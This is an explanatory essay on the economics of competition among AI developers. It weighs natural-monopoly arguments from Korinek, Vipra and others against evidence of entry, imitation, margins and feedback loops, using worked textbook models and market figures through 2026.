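# Would scale economies let one AI firm dominate? Economists on natural monopoly and competition in AI

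## The question, the three papers and the basic economics

If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do a large part of the world's paid work, one firm, a handful or very many might supply it. Economists study this question in industrial organisation, the branch of economics concerned with how firms compete and how many of them a market can support. A single supplier is a concern because a developer spends heavily to train a foundation model (a large AI model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses) but then spends little on each answer it gives. Water mains and power grids have the same cost pattern, and most towns have one network of each. Yet many developers have built leading AI models, and the prices they charge have fallen.

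Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, set these two facts against each other in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They end by asking whether one dominant firm will provide the AI that major parts of the world economy run on, or whether a diverse set of providers will.

### Costs, prices and entry

In a simple model, a firm's total cost of producing Q units is F + cQ. F is the fixed cost, which the firm has to spend before its first sale, and c is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. For an AI developer, F is mostly the cost of training and c is mostly the cost of computing one more answer. If F is $1 billion, c is 50 cents and Q is 1 billion units, one firm making everything spends $1.5 billion. Two firms making half each spend $1.25 billion apiece, or $2.5 billion together. The total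 is $1 billion higher because both firms pay the fixed cost.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more firms could. OpenStax's *11.3 Regulating Natural Monopolies* explains that this typically happens when fixed costs are large relative to variable ones. The firm then has economies of scale, meaning that its average cost, F/Q + c, falls as its output Q grows. If the fixed cost F is $1 billion and the variable cost c is 50 cents per unit, the average cost is $1.50 at a billion units and 60 cents at ten billion. A newcomer that sells only 100 million units has an average cost of $10.50, so scale is also a barrier to entry.

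Economies of scope apply the same logic across products. They exist when one producer can serve several uses more cheaply than several specialised producers could. Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into pre-training, which produces the general model; fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular use; and running the model. If pre-training costs F and each fine-tuning costs f, one firm serving two uses spends F + 2f before its first sale, while two specialists that each train their own model spend 2F + 2f. An earlier draft of their paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023), *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, gives planning holidays and checking computer code as two uses for one language model, a wider range than most industrial plants could serve.

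A natural monopoly won't necessarily end up with one firm, because the definition only compares costs, and duplication can persist for a long time. The size of the waste relative to the market also matters. In the example, a second training run adds two thirds to the industry's total cost. If sales grew to 200 billion units with F unchanged, one firm's total cost would be $101 billion, and a second training run would add about 1 percent. The market would still be a natural monopoly, but having one firm would save relatively little. And if marginal cost rises as a firm runs short of chips or electricity, two firms can be cheaper than one.

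Even where a single producer would have the lowest costs, buyers may not benefit from the saving. Vipra and Korinek point out in a footnote that training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs, so a single producer would be efficient in principle, but it would also have substantial market power. It could avoid the duplicate training costs and still charge more than two competing producers would.

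How much rivals charge depends on how alike their products are. In Bertrand competition, firms sell near-identical products and compete on price alone. If one charges 60 cents, the other can take every customer by charging 59, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches marginal cost. Buyers benefit, but the price is ruinous for sellers with high fixed costs. At 50 cents a unit, both firms in the example cover their running costs, but neither recovers any of its $1 billion. Then either a firm leaves, the products become less alike, or investors keep covering the losses in the hope of later profits. Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing in late 2024 was close to this state, since many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs.

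Firms that have not yet entered a market can also hold prices down. A new firm can enter a contestable market when the incumbent charges too much or falls behind. Baumol and Lee's *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development* sets out a strict version, the perfectly contestable market, in which entry and exit are costless. A lone firm in such a market could not charge more than its average cost, $1.50 in the example, because a newcomer would take its customers and could leave without loss if the incumbent then cut its price.

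A market is not strictly contestable if entrants face sunk costs, money that a firm cannot get back when it leaves. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, an essay on the history of the theory, identifies these costs as the barrier to entry, rather than economies of scale as such. An AI developer that gives up can rent out or sell its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on training a model that customers passed over. Frontier AI is therefore not contestable in the strict sense. Korinek and Vipra use the word more loosely when they cite xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in March 2023, whose model ranked among the top three within 17 months. They take this as a sign of how contestable the market is for anyone willing to spend enough, though only the very rich could enter on those terms.

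### Four markets

Talk of an AI monopoly often slides between four markets that have different sellers and different economics.

Dominance is clearest in chips. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate from the bank Wells Fargo that in February 2024 Nvidia held 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. They also describe the market for foundation models as fiercely competitive, so Nvidia's position is not evidence that one firm dominates models. It does show that a competitive market can depend on a supplier with hardly any rivals, and such a supplier may keep much of the profit that its customers lose by competing with one another.

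The argument about natural monopoly mainly concerns frontier models, which are the most capable models available at a given time. Staying at the frontier means paying for ever larger training runs, so F keeps growing.

Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier even in 2023, when they thought the frontier itself would tend towards monopoly. Far more engineers can build such models, and many of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their trained parameters and run them. In terms of the example, the developer of an open-weight model pays F, and any number of other firms can then sell the model's output at a price near c without paying F again. Korinek and Vipra point out that a trained model is non-rivalrous, which means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so the efficient price for the model itself is zero.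 Training a model is a natural monopoly, but running one has much weaker scale economies. Followers also catch up with the frontier quickly. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that stood alone in Vipra and Korinek's 2023 draft, had many equals a little over a year later.

Applications are the products that people and businesses use, such as chatbots, coding assistants, office software and medical tools. A model developer may lack things that its customers in this market have. Vipra and Korinek point out that a hospital group already has treatment records it can use to fine-tune a model, while OpenAI would have to buy such data to provide health care itself. Their main worry about this market is that a firm with power over frontier models could extend that power into applications, where competition would otherwise keep prices low.

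The same sales can look competitive or concentrated depending on how an analyst defines the market. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce for the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products took 30 percent. In the market for applications, these were two large sellers, neither with a majority. But both companies' products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, so in the market for models, a single firm supplied the products that took 69 percent of the spending.

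### Dominating AI and dominating the economy

A firm could control the whole market for AI models and still be a small part of the economy. Korinek and Vipra put the generative AI market of 2023 at $3 billion in a world economy of $100 trillion, or 0.003 percent. How much a monopoly would matter depends on how far the technology goes. They cite forecasts by banks and consultancies that it may underpin 7 to 10 percent of world output within a decade. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that generative AI would add only 0.07 percent a year to growth. They write that market concentration in AI will be "a footnote in economic history" if Acemoglu's view is right.

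The other extreme is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every task humans can. Korinek and Vipra argue that in this scenario the market for foundation models would be the entire economy, because a model could do any cognitive work and, with suitable machinery, physical work too, in any occupation or industry where people allow it. Anyone buying labour could then buy a model's services instead. In the 2023 draft, they write that incumbents may, in the limit, compete for the whole economy rather than a single market. They call the scenario speculative but ask economists to prepare for it, partly because they expect control of such systems to bring political and social power as well as profit.

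The argument shows only that AGI could be used across the economy. Electricity also goes into nearly everything an economy makes, yet power companies collect a modest part of national income. If several developers had AGI and undercut one another as Bertrand's firms do, the price of AI work would fall towards the cost of the computing it requires. Most of the gain would then go to buyers, or to whoever owned the scarce chips, land and energy. For one firm to dominate the economy, AI would have to do nearly all the work and that firm would have to control the AI. AGI meets the first condition by definition, but it doesn't guarantee the second.

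### The three papers

Korinek co-wrote all three papers that bear on the question, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. His profile page at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, *Anton Korinek*, lists a seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, one of the developers whose market the first paper analyses.

"Concentrating Intelligence", the paper about market structure, examines how the costs of foundation models shape competition, what could lead to concentration, and what antitrust authorities might do. It began in September 2023 as a working paper of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, with Vipra as first author and the subtitle "The Invisible Hand of ChatGPT". Korinek's website lists a February 2024 version under the current main title. Korinek and Vipra presented the paper to the journal *Economic Policy*'s panel in Brussels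 that April. In November 2024 they revised it again for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' working papers. By then, the market had gone from having one clear leader to being crowded. The final article, Korinek and Vipra (2025), appeared in *Economic Policy* in January 2025.

The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim about natural monopoly after 2023. The 2023 abstract says the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". The November 2024 abstract omits the term and says only that economies of scale and scope may push towards concentration, though the body of the paper still describes a growing force towards natural monopoly. The published abstract says those economies "may" produce natural monopolies in the future. How strongly a quotation from the paper supports the view that AI is a natural monopoly therefore depends on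 which version it comes from.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) is about the economy as a whole. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford University. The paper reviews other economists' models to answer two questions: under what conditions AI would end the roughly constant growth rate of the industrial era, and what would then happen to wages and to the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. The Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced an early version in February of that year. The opening of that version lists market structure among the things AI could transform, then sets it aside to focus on growth, wages and the labour share. An NBER working paper followed in October 2023. Trammell and Korinek rewrote it in September 2025 as a shorter and more technical review, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published the paper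 in 2026.

In the last of the three papers, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens to output and wages as machines take over ever more complex tasks on the way to full automation, and whether wages ultimately rise or collapse. Donghyun Suh was at the University of Virginia when the paper came out. The representative firm in their model stands for competitive producers in general and takes prices as given, so the model leaves out rivalry between AI developers. The current text is still the working paper of March 2024. The NBER's record lists no journal version, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a later paper from the Anthropic Institute, cites the 2024 text.

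## Training costs, entry and the number of AI firms

Pre-training is the largest of the fixed costs that Korinek and Vipra describe. They cite an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, so the full cost is higher. Fine-tuning costs much less, even including the wages of people who label data and rate the model's answers. The marginal cost comes from inference, or running the finished model. In November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of output from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to OpenAI's own cost.

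Over 15 years, leading developers increased the compute used to train their largest models by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Their spending on it grew more slowly, by a factor of about 3.1 a year, because chips became cheaper. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, a summary of Korinek's November 2024 talk, extends the trend to $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030. Korinek and Vipra warn against taking such extrapolations too literally, since no sector can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

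Korinek and Vipra's central claim is that as the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. But better models also do more work, so the market grows and can support more firms. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will rise faster.

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made a natural-monopoly argument about machine learning in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts that the argument rested on the same pattern of expensive training and cheap answers. Narechania conceded that duplicating software wasted less than duplicating a power grid, because software was cheap to develop by comparison. That concession was reasonable for ordinary software but is much weaker for models that cost billions.

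### A worked example

A textbook model, not taken from Korinek and Vipra, can illustrate how cost and market size have opposite effects on the number of firms.

Suppose N identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the price then settles at the level where buyers take the total. Economists call this Cournot competition. It is gentler than Bertrand competition, because no firm can take the whole market by shaving its price. Let demand be a straight line, p = a − bQ, and let each unit cost c to produce. When every firm makes its best choice given what the others sell, the markup p − c is (a − c)/(N + 1). Each firm then earns S/(N + 1)² before paying its fixed cost F, where S = (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market in dollars. Firms keep entering until these earnings only just cover F, which gives

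N = √(S/F) − 1.

With S at $100 billion and F at $1 billion, the market supports 9 firms. Suppose F triples each year for two years, to $9 billion. If S doubles each year, to $400 billion, the market supports 5 firms. If S also triples each year, it still supports 9. If F keeps tripling and S keeps doubling, the market supports only one firm six years from the start. The formula has a square root because an entrant takes a share of sales and also lowers every firm's markup, so a market has to grow about fourfold to support twice as many firms.

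The starting figures also give a value for the duplicated training costs that Vipra and Korinek discussed in 2023. In the table, the buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

| Arrangement | Buyers' gain | Profit after training costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, selling at marginal cost | $50bn | −$1bn | $49bn |
| One firm, setting its own price | $12.5bn | $24bn | $36.5bn |
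| Four firms | $32bn | $12bn | $44bn |
| Nine firms | $40.5bn | $0 | $40.5bn |

A single producer gives the best result only if someone makes it sell at marginal cost and covers its loss. If it sets its own price, total surplus is lower than with nine firms, even though the nine spend $8 billion on duplicate training. Free entry isn't ideal either, since total surplus would be higher with four firms than with nine.

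### Why a price war can end in monopoly

The formula does not apply under Bertrand competition, where even two firms would each lose their entire fixed cost, however large the market. A cautious newcomer would foresee this and stay out. In the long run, the market would have only one firm, which could charge a monopoly price. Low prices and heavy losses are therefore poor evidence that a market will stay competitive.

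Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many entrants lost money for years until a shake-out left one or a few firms. They also describe several deals in 2024 that look like early exits. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying competitive played an important part in these deals.

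Limited capacity can prevent such a war. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor who reject the natural-monopoly argument, give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is running at full capacity, a second firm may be able to expand supply more cheaply than the first. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which build capacity first and then compete on price can end up charging Cournot prices, because a firm without spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals.

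AI developers commit to capacity in advance. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its planned stock-market listing. About 70 percent of that sum is non-cancellable. While compute is scarce, such contracts limit how many customers each developer can serve, which supports prices. If the industry ever has more compute than it can sell, the contracts would push prices down, because a developer that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them loses little by selling spare computing time very cheaply.

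### When firms choose their own fixed costs

So far F has been a given, like the price of a factory, but AI developers decide how much to spend on training. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied industries where firms choose how much to spend on making their product more attractive, mainly through advertising and research. He called this spending an endogenous sunk cost. When the market doubles, a better product brings in roughly twice as much profit, so firms have reason to spend more on quality. The new revenue then goes into larger budgets instead of supporting more firms.

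Sutton developed the argument further in a 1998 book. Suppose N equal firms share a market with total sales R. Each has to cover its fixed cost F from its own sales, so F is at most R/N. Suppose one firm then spends k times as much as the others on a better product and earns a profit, before that spending, equal to a fraction s of the industry's sales. It gains sR and pays at most kR/N, so the move is worthwhile whenever N is greater than k/s. A market with more equal firms than that won't last, because one of them will outspend the others. If tripling the training budget earned a profit, before that spending, equal to 30 percent of industry sales, the limit would be ten firms, and at 60 percent it would be five. The limit doesn't depend on R, so a bigger market doesn't raise it.

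AI fits the theory well in one respect. Developers can improve quality through fixed spending and roughly predict the gain, because they have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training compute and model quality. How much profit the extra quality brings is less certain. Goldstein and Salib point out that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. Unless buyers value small improvements highly, this makes s small relative to k and leaves room for more firms.

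Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time it runs. This adds to marginal cost, so it doesn't favor large sellers the way a bigger training run does.

The limit is also looser when customers want different things, because a better coding model may not attract people who mainly want a chatbot. According to InterCapital, about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while OpenAI depends mostly on consumers. That separation may not last, because OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

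### Entry and market shares since 2023

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought OpenAI could lose its lead. They wrote that the cost of compute for the models of the time was "not high enough to deter entry for long", and they expected the real barrier to entry to come with larger models.

Companies entered the market quickly. In *Neural Network Effects*, an October 2024 article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. By November the count was 16. The market was still tiny, so investors in these companies were paying for a share of the much larger market they expected later.

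The leading firms' models were also closely matched. Korinek and Vipra used the LMSYS leaderboard, on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model had a 55 percent chance of beating Google DeepMind's and a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. The same formula gives it about a 71 percent chance of beating the original GPT-4. Ratings based on everyday requests may hide larger differences on hard ones. Korinek also suspected that some Chinese models ranked high partly because their makers had tuned them for chat.

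The count of 16 overstates how crowded the frontier was, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by then. In early 2026, Goldstein and Salib named only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as frontier developers. So the frontier grew from one firm to about four within a year or so of the first draft, then stopped adding firms even though the market kept growing. One would expect this from Sutton's argument.

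The ranking of the leading firms has also changed. OpenAI's models dominated the spending figures for 2023, in which Anthropic was too small to list separately. InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $87 million in January 2024 and $47 billion in late May 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). These figures are not market shares, since they leave out Google and every other seller, but OpenAI has clearly lost the position it held in 2023.

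Anthropic's position isn't secure either. Mowshowitz thinks its models lost ground to OpenAI's that quarter, and The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to new models and aggressive price cuts. The recovery then stalled, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in annualized revenue over two months.

### Have costs outrun the market?

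OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized sales of about $107 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $3 billion for the whole market in 2023. Sales have therefore roughly tripled every year, about as fast as the long-run trend in training costs. This matches the case in the worked example where the number of firms stays the same. The match is only rough, because sales are not the same as S and the cost trend comes from earlier years.

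Developers' actual spending is harder to establish. A *Private Company Research Note* on Anthropic, based on leaked documents, puts the company's 2025 training costs at $4.1 billion. Galileo Research (2026) repeats projections, first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Anthropic's training costs will peak at about $30 billion and OpenAI's will reach $121 billion in 2028. These figures cover all of a company's training spending, so they exceed the cost of any single model.

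The main weakness in Goldstein and Salib's case is what they count as fixed costs, F. They argue that these costs are small relative to demand, comparing OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion with a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 and about $5 billion for running the company's models. But Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cite accounts that reached the press and put OpenAI's costs that year at $34 billion and its operating loss at nearly $21 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mostly to research and expansion, and don't think they show that earlier models were unprofitable. That may be true, but they also say that rivals catch up within months. Research spending therefore belongs in F, because a developer that cut it would soon fall behind.

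### Prices and margins

The price of using AI models has fallen steeply. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92 percent while improving the model. In 2025 it launched o3 at $10 per million input tokens, then charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Profit margins haven't necessarily shrunk, because the cost of running models has fallen too.

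By 2026 at least one leading developer was charging well above its running costs. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44 percent in that quarter. Galileo Research cites a margin of over 70 percent for inference alone. Both margins imply prices above marginal cost, so the near-Bertrand competition that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024 no longer fits Anthropic.

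Much of that margin covers fixed costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating profit was 10 percent of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and some other items. In the third quarter, the ratio of its revenue to its compute costs fell to about 1.7, and Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. This suggests a shortage of capacity, which would also help explain how margins could rise among such close rivals.

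OpenAI is in a much weaker position. GameBusiness.jp puts its operating loss for the third quarter at about $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. As long as investors cover losses of this size, more firms can stay at the frontier than the market could support on its own. The number of firms in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how many will remain when funding becomes harder to get.

### What cheap imitation does

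Goldstein and Salib's best argument concerns firms that follow the leaders. They write that developers of open-weight models, including Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, regularly release models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3 in 2024, and V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics replied that the $5 million left out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib agree, but argue that anyone can now use that research to train a similar model for about the same price. They also cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years.

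This goes further than Vipra and Korinek expected in 2023. They cited research showing that small models trained on larger models' answers imitated their style but lacked their breadth.

Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. A second company could soon build a line cheaply and compete on price, so the first would not keep its monopoly for long. The comparison works for models behind the frontier but less well at the frontier, where the leader has to train a new and more expensive model every year to keep its best customers.

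Imitation also makes that new line harder to pay for. If a model stays ahead for six months, a developer that spent $1 billion on it needs about $170 million a month above running costs to recover that, and one that spent $10 billion needs about $1.7 billion a month. If imitators catch up in three months, both monthly figures double. Cheap imitation thus lowers the fixed cost for followers and raises the margin that a leader needs, so it can increase the number of firms behind the frontier while reducing the number at it. It also makes outspending rivals less rewarding, which lowers s in Sutton's argument and weakens the tendency towards one dominant firm.

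Some followers don't need to recover their training costs by selling models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earns money from advertising. Free models limit what any firm can charge for work those models do well. Even a lone firm at the frontier could then charge monopoly prices only for work that six-month-old models cannot do, unless it found a way to widen its lead.

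## How a leading firm could become hard to catch

A developer that leads by only six months has little power over its customers. It would have more if it could widen that lead or keep customers after losing the lead. Korinek and Vipra worry about market tipping, a shift from several competing firms to one dominant firm, driven by advantages that grow with size. On earlier digital platforms, economies of scale and scope combined with network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia. AI adds an intelligence feedback loop, in which a firm's better models help it build the next ones sooner.

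### Users and their data

A product has a network effect when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Social networks depend on this, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe gains nothing when a neighbour subscribes. Korinek and Vipra therefore expect network effects to matter much less for AI models than for platforms. That could change if outside businesses build on a chatbot. By late 2024, people had made more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT, some of them linked to services such as travel planning.

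Data feedback loops are a more plausible danger. More users generate more data, which can improve the model and attract still more users. But Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of better models. They also cite *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which the economist Joshua Gans showed that learning from data can favour a lagging firm if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

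Suppose quality rises with the logarithm of the number of users a firm has learned from, and the leader has learned from 100 million users and the follower from 10 million. Another million users would increase the leader's total by 1 percent and the follower's by 10 percent, so the follower's quality would rise nearly ten times as much. The follower could therefore justify a bigger discount to win those users.

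A rival that can catch up with the leader may still be unable to overtake it. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) modelled two firms that compete on price and learn from their customers up to some ceiling. When each firm pools what it learns from all its own customers, a firm that wins the market once keeps winning it. An entrant with less data can break into the market only if it will eventually make a better product from the data.

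For example, say the incumbent has nothing left to learn. The entrant's product is worth $5 less per customer than the incumbent's this year, but a year of data would make it worth $1 more in every later year. The entrant can undercut the incumbent by $5 now and charge $1 more from then on. If it values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, those future dollars are worth $9 today, which is more than the $5 discount. If the two products would end up equally good, the entrant would never recover its $5.

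How well a leader's data protects it also depends on whether rivals can get similar data elsewhere. Gans considers trade in data between firms a key factor in whether market power emerges and lasts. Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh (2025), in *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?*, similarly find, using a different model, that better AI helps data-rich firms most, but that access to processed data lets firms with weaker AI compete. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, is more pessimistic, using the case of Google's search monopoly to argue that power increasingly comes from controlling how future data is generated and who can use it, so sharing an old dataset may not help entrants much.

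Customer inertia can protect a leading firm even if its data does not. Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to several chatbots. An assistant that learns its user's preferences is also harder to leave, because a new one has to learn them from the beginning. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning and show that it creates a switching cost that grows with use.

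Personal learning and pooled learning are stronger together than either is alone. Customers who expect to stay with a product want to pick the one that others will pick, since it will improve faster. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google's search engine probably has network effects for this reason, although switching to Bing is free. AI assistants could gain the same advantage. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, identify personalised agents, which carry out tasks for a particular user, as the next area of competition.

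So far, inertia has not kept any developer safely ahead. In its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks which models offer the best performance for their price. The number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically kept that position for only a few months. Business customers can also send different requests to different models, though this becomes harder once they have built one developer's agents into their own systems. The OECD warns that security concerns about such agents could raise switching costs and push buyers towards bundles from large, integrated companies.

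### Chips, clouds, data and office software

Vertical integration means one firm controls successive stages of supply, such as chips, models and applications. Google designs AI chips, trains its own models and puts them into Gmail and Google Docs. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, also design AI chips, and Microsoft has built AI into its office software.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect the AI market to concentrate because established companies control complementary assets, which a firm needs to make money from an invention. They list six for AI: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, performance benchmarks, non-public training data and user feedback. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep imitators out for long, but established companies can ration access to these assets and confine newcomers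 to applications, as happened with smartphones.

OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit this prediction. Both were newcomers that became leading sellers of models, not just application makers, but they relied on established technology companies for money and computing. Azoulay and colleagues also accept that technical change can make an asset less valuable, and that firms not yet founded may control the assets that matter later.

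The main danger for competition is foreclosure, in which an integrated firm denies rivals an input or a route to customers, or offers them worse terms. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider, and was also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Its leverage has since weakened. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October.

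Control over data and distribution could also make a leading firm hard to catch. Google trains models on material from YouTube, and Meta uses material from Facebook and Instagram. Data-rich companies also restrict the programs that other developers use to collect training data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) identify phone operating systems, office software and online platforms as possible bottlenecks. If the owner of one of these also sells AI, a rival with a better product may struggle to reach customers.

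Integration can also lower prices by removing a double markup. Suppose a cloud monopolist supplies computing to a model monopolist, each unit of computing costs $20 to provide, and customers buy 100 − p units of AI at a price of p dollars. As separate firms, the cloud company charges $60 and the developer charges $80, so customers buy 20 units. If the two merge, the combined firm maximizes its profit by charging $60, and customers buy 40 units. The firms' joint profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600.

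The argument depends on both firms having market power. If competition keeps model developers from adding a markup, a merger has no second markup to remove, but it may still harm rivals that need the cloud. The usual efficiency case for integration therefore gets weaker as the model market becomes more competitive. Mergers can have other benefits, such as lower transaction costs and better quality control.

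Large technology companies also have reasons to help independent developers. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic, so they gain when it succeeds, even though Google sells competing models. Azoulay and colleagues think the best hope for open competition may be a "rogue" giant that gives models away to weaken its rivals, as Meta did with Llama. But competition would then depend on one company's strategy, which may change.

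### The intelligence feedback loop

The forces discussed so far also operate in other industries. AI differs because a model can help design its successor, so a lead in research can speed up further research. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could carry the leading developer further ahead, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that improves itself without human help could leave one firm with a large monopoly.

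Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for research that makes this condition precise:

g = k · A^(−β) · E^λ.

A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly more effort speeds up progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. Their ratio, λ/β, is called the returns to research.

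The equation describes a whole economy, but one can apply it to two rival developers as an illustration. Suppose AI does all their research. A better model gets more research out of the same chips, so each firm's effort is its technology multiplied by its compute, E = A × C. The growth rate becomes

g = k · A^(λ−β) · C^λ.

If both firms have the same compute, the leader grows faster only if λ is greater than β, meaning that its better model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Its proportional lead then widens. If λ equals β, this lead stays the same. If λ is less than β, the follower grows faster and the lead shrinks towards zero.

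Unequal compute can preserve a lead even when λ is smaller than β. With constant compute, A^(β−λ) eventually grows in proportion to C^λ multiplied by time. Both firms have had the same amount of time, so the ratio of their technologies tends to

(C₁/C₂)^(λ/(β−λ)).

This formula does not include the starting lead, so only relative compute matters in the long run. The same limit applies if both firms' compute grows at the same steady rate. The table shows the eventual lead of a firm with twice its rival's research resources. The middle column shows the lead without the feedback loop, when effort depends only on those resources.

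| Returns to research (λ/β) | Lead without the feedback loop | Lead with the feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 3/5 | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 9/10 | 1.9 times | 512 times |
| Above 1 | More than 2 times | No limit |

When returns to research are low, the feedback loop adds little to what a larger budget would achieve. When they are near 1, small changes in the estimate greatly change the size of the lead. If efficiency doubles every year, a firm that is 1.4 times as efficient as its rival is six months ahead, and a firm that is 2.8 times as efficient is a year and a half ahead.

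A follower with enough extra compute can catch the leader even when λ is greater than β. Suppose λ/β is 5 and the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's. A follower with more than about 1.7 times the leader's compute would grow faster than the leader, because it does nearly as much research and each step is easier when it is further behind. But it has to get the extra compute early, because the amount it needs rises as the gap widens.

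### How large are the returns to research?

Estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. Economists infer the ratio by comparing the growth of technology with the growth of research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of about 1/3 for the whole economy. At that value, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent.

The figure may be higher for AI systems doing research. As a larger share of people went into research, the average ability of researchers probably fell, so the number of researchers overstates how much effort grew. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 3/5. An AI developer can avoid the decline in ability by running many copies of its best model. Neither estimate is high enough for a lead to widen without limit.

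Data from the semiconductor industry suggest a much higher figure, about 5, because chip efficiency grew five times as fast as the research workforce. But this figure assumes that advances in other industries contributed nothing to chipmakers' progress. It also applies to chipmakers, not to most AI developers. When Nvidia improves its chips, every developer that buys them benefits, so faster chip research widens one developer's lead only if that developer designs its own chips or gets better access to chips than its rivals.

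Software is closer to what AI developers do. Trammell and Korinek report that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency. This implies a ratio above 1. They warn that the calculation leaves out spillovers and other inputs. One obvious input is compute for experiments. If it grew as fast as compute for the largest training runs, by a factor of 4.1 a year, the same efficiency gains would imply a ratio of only about 0.5. The two ways of counting effort therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a lead would widen.

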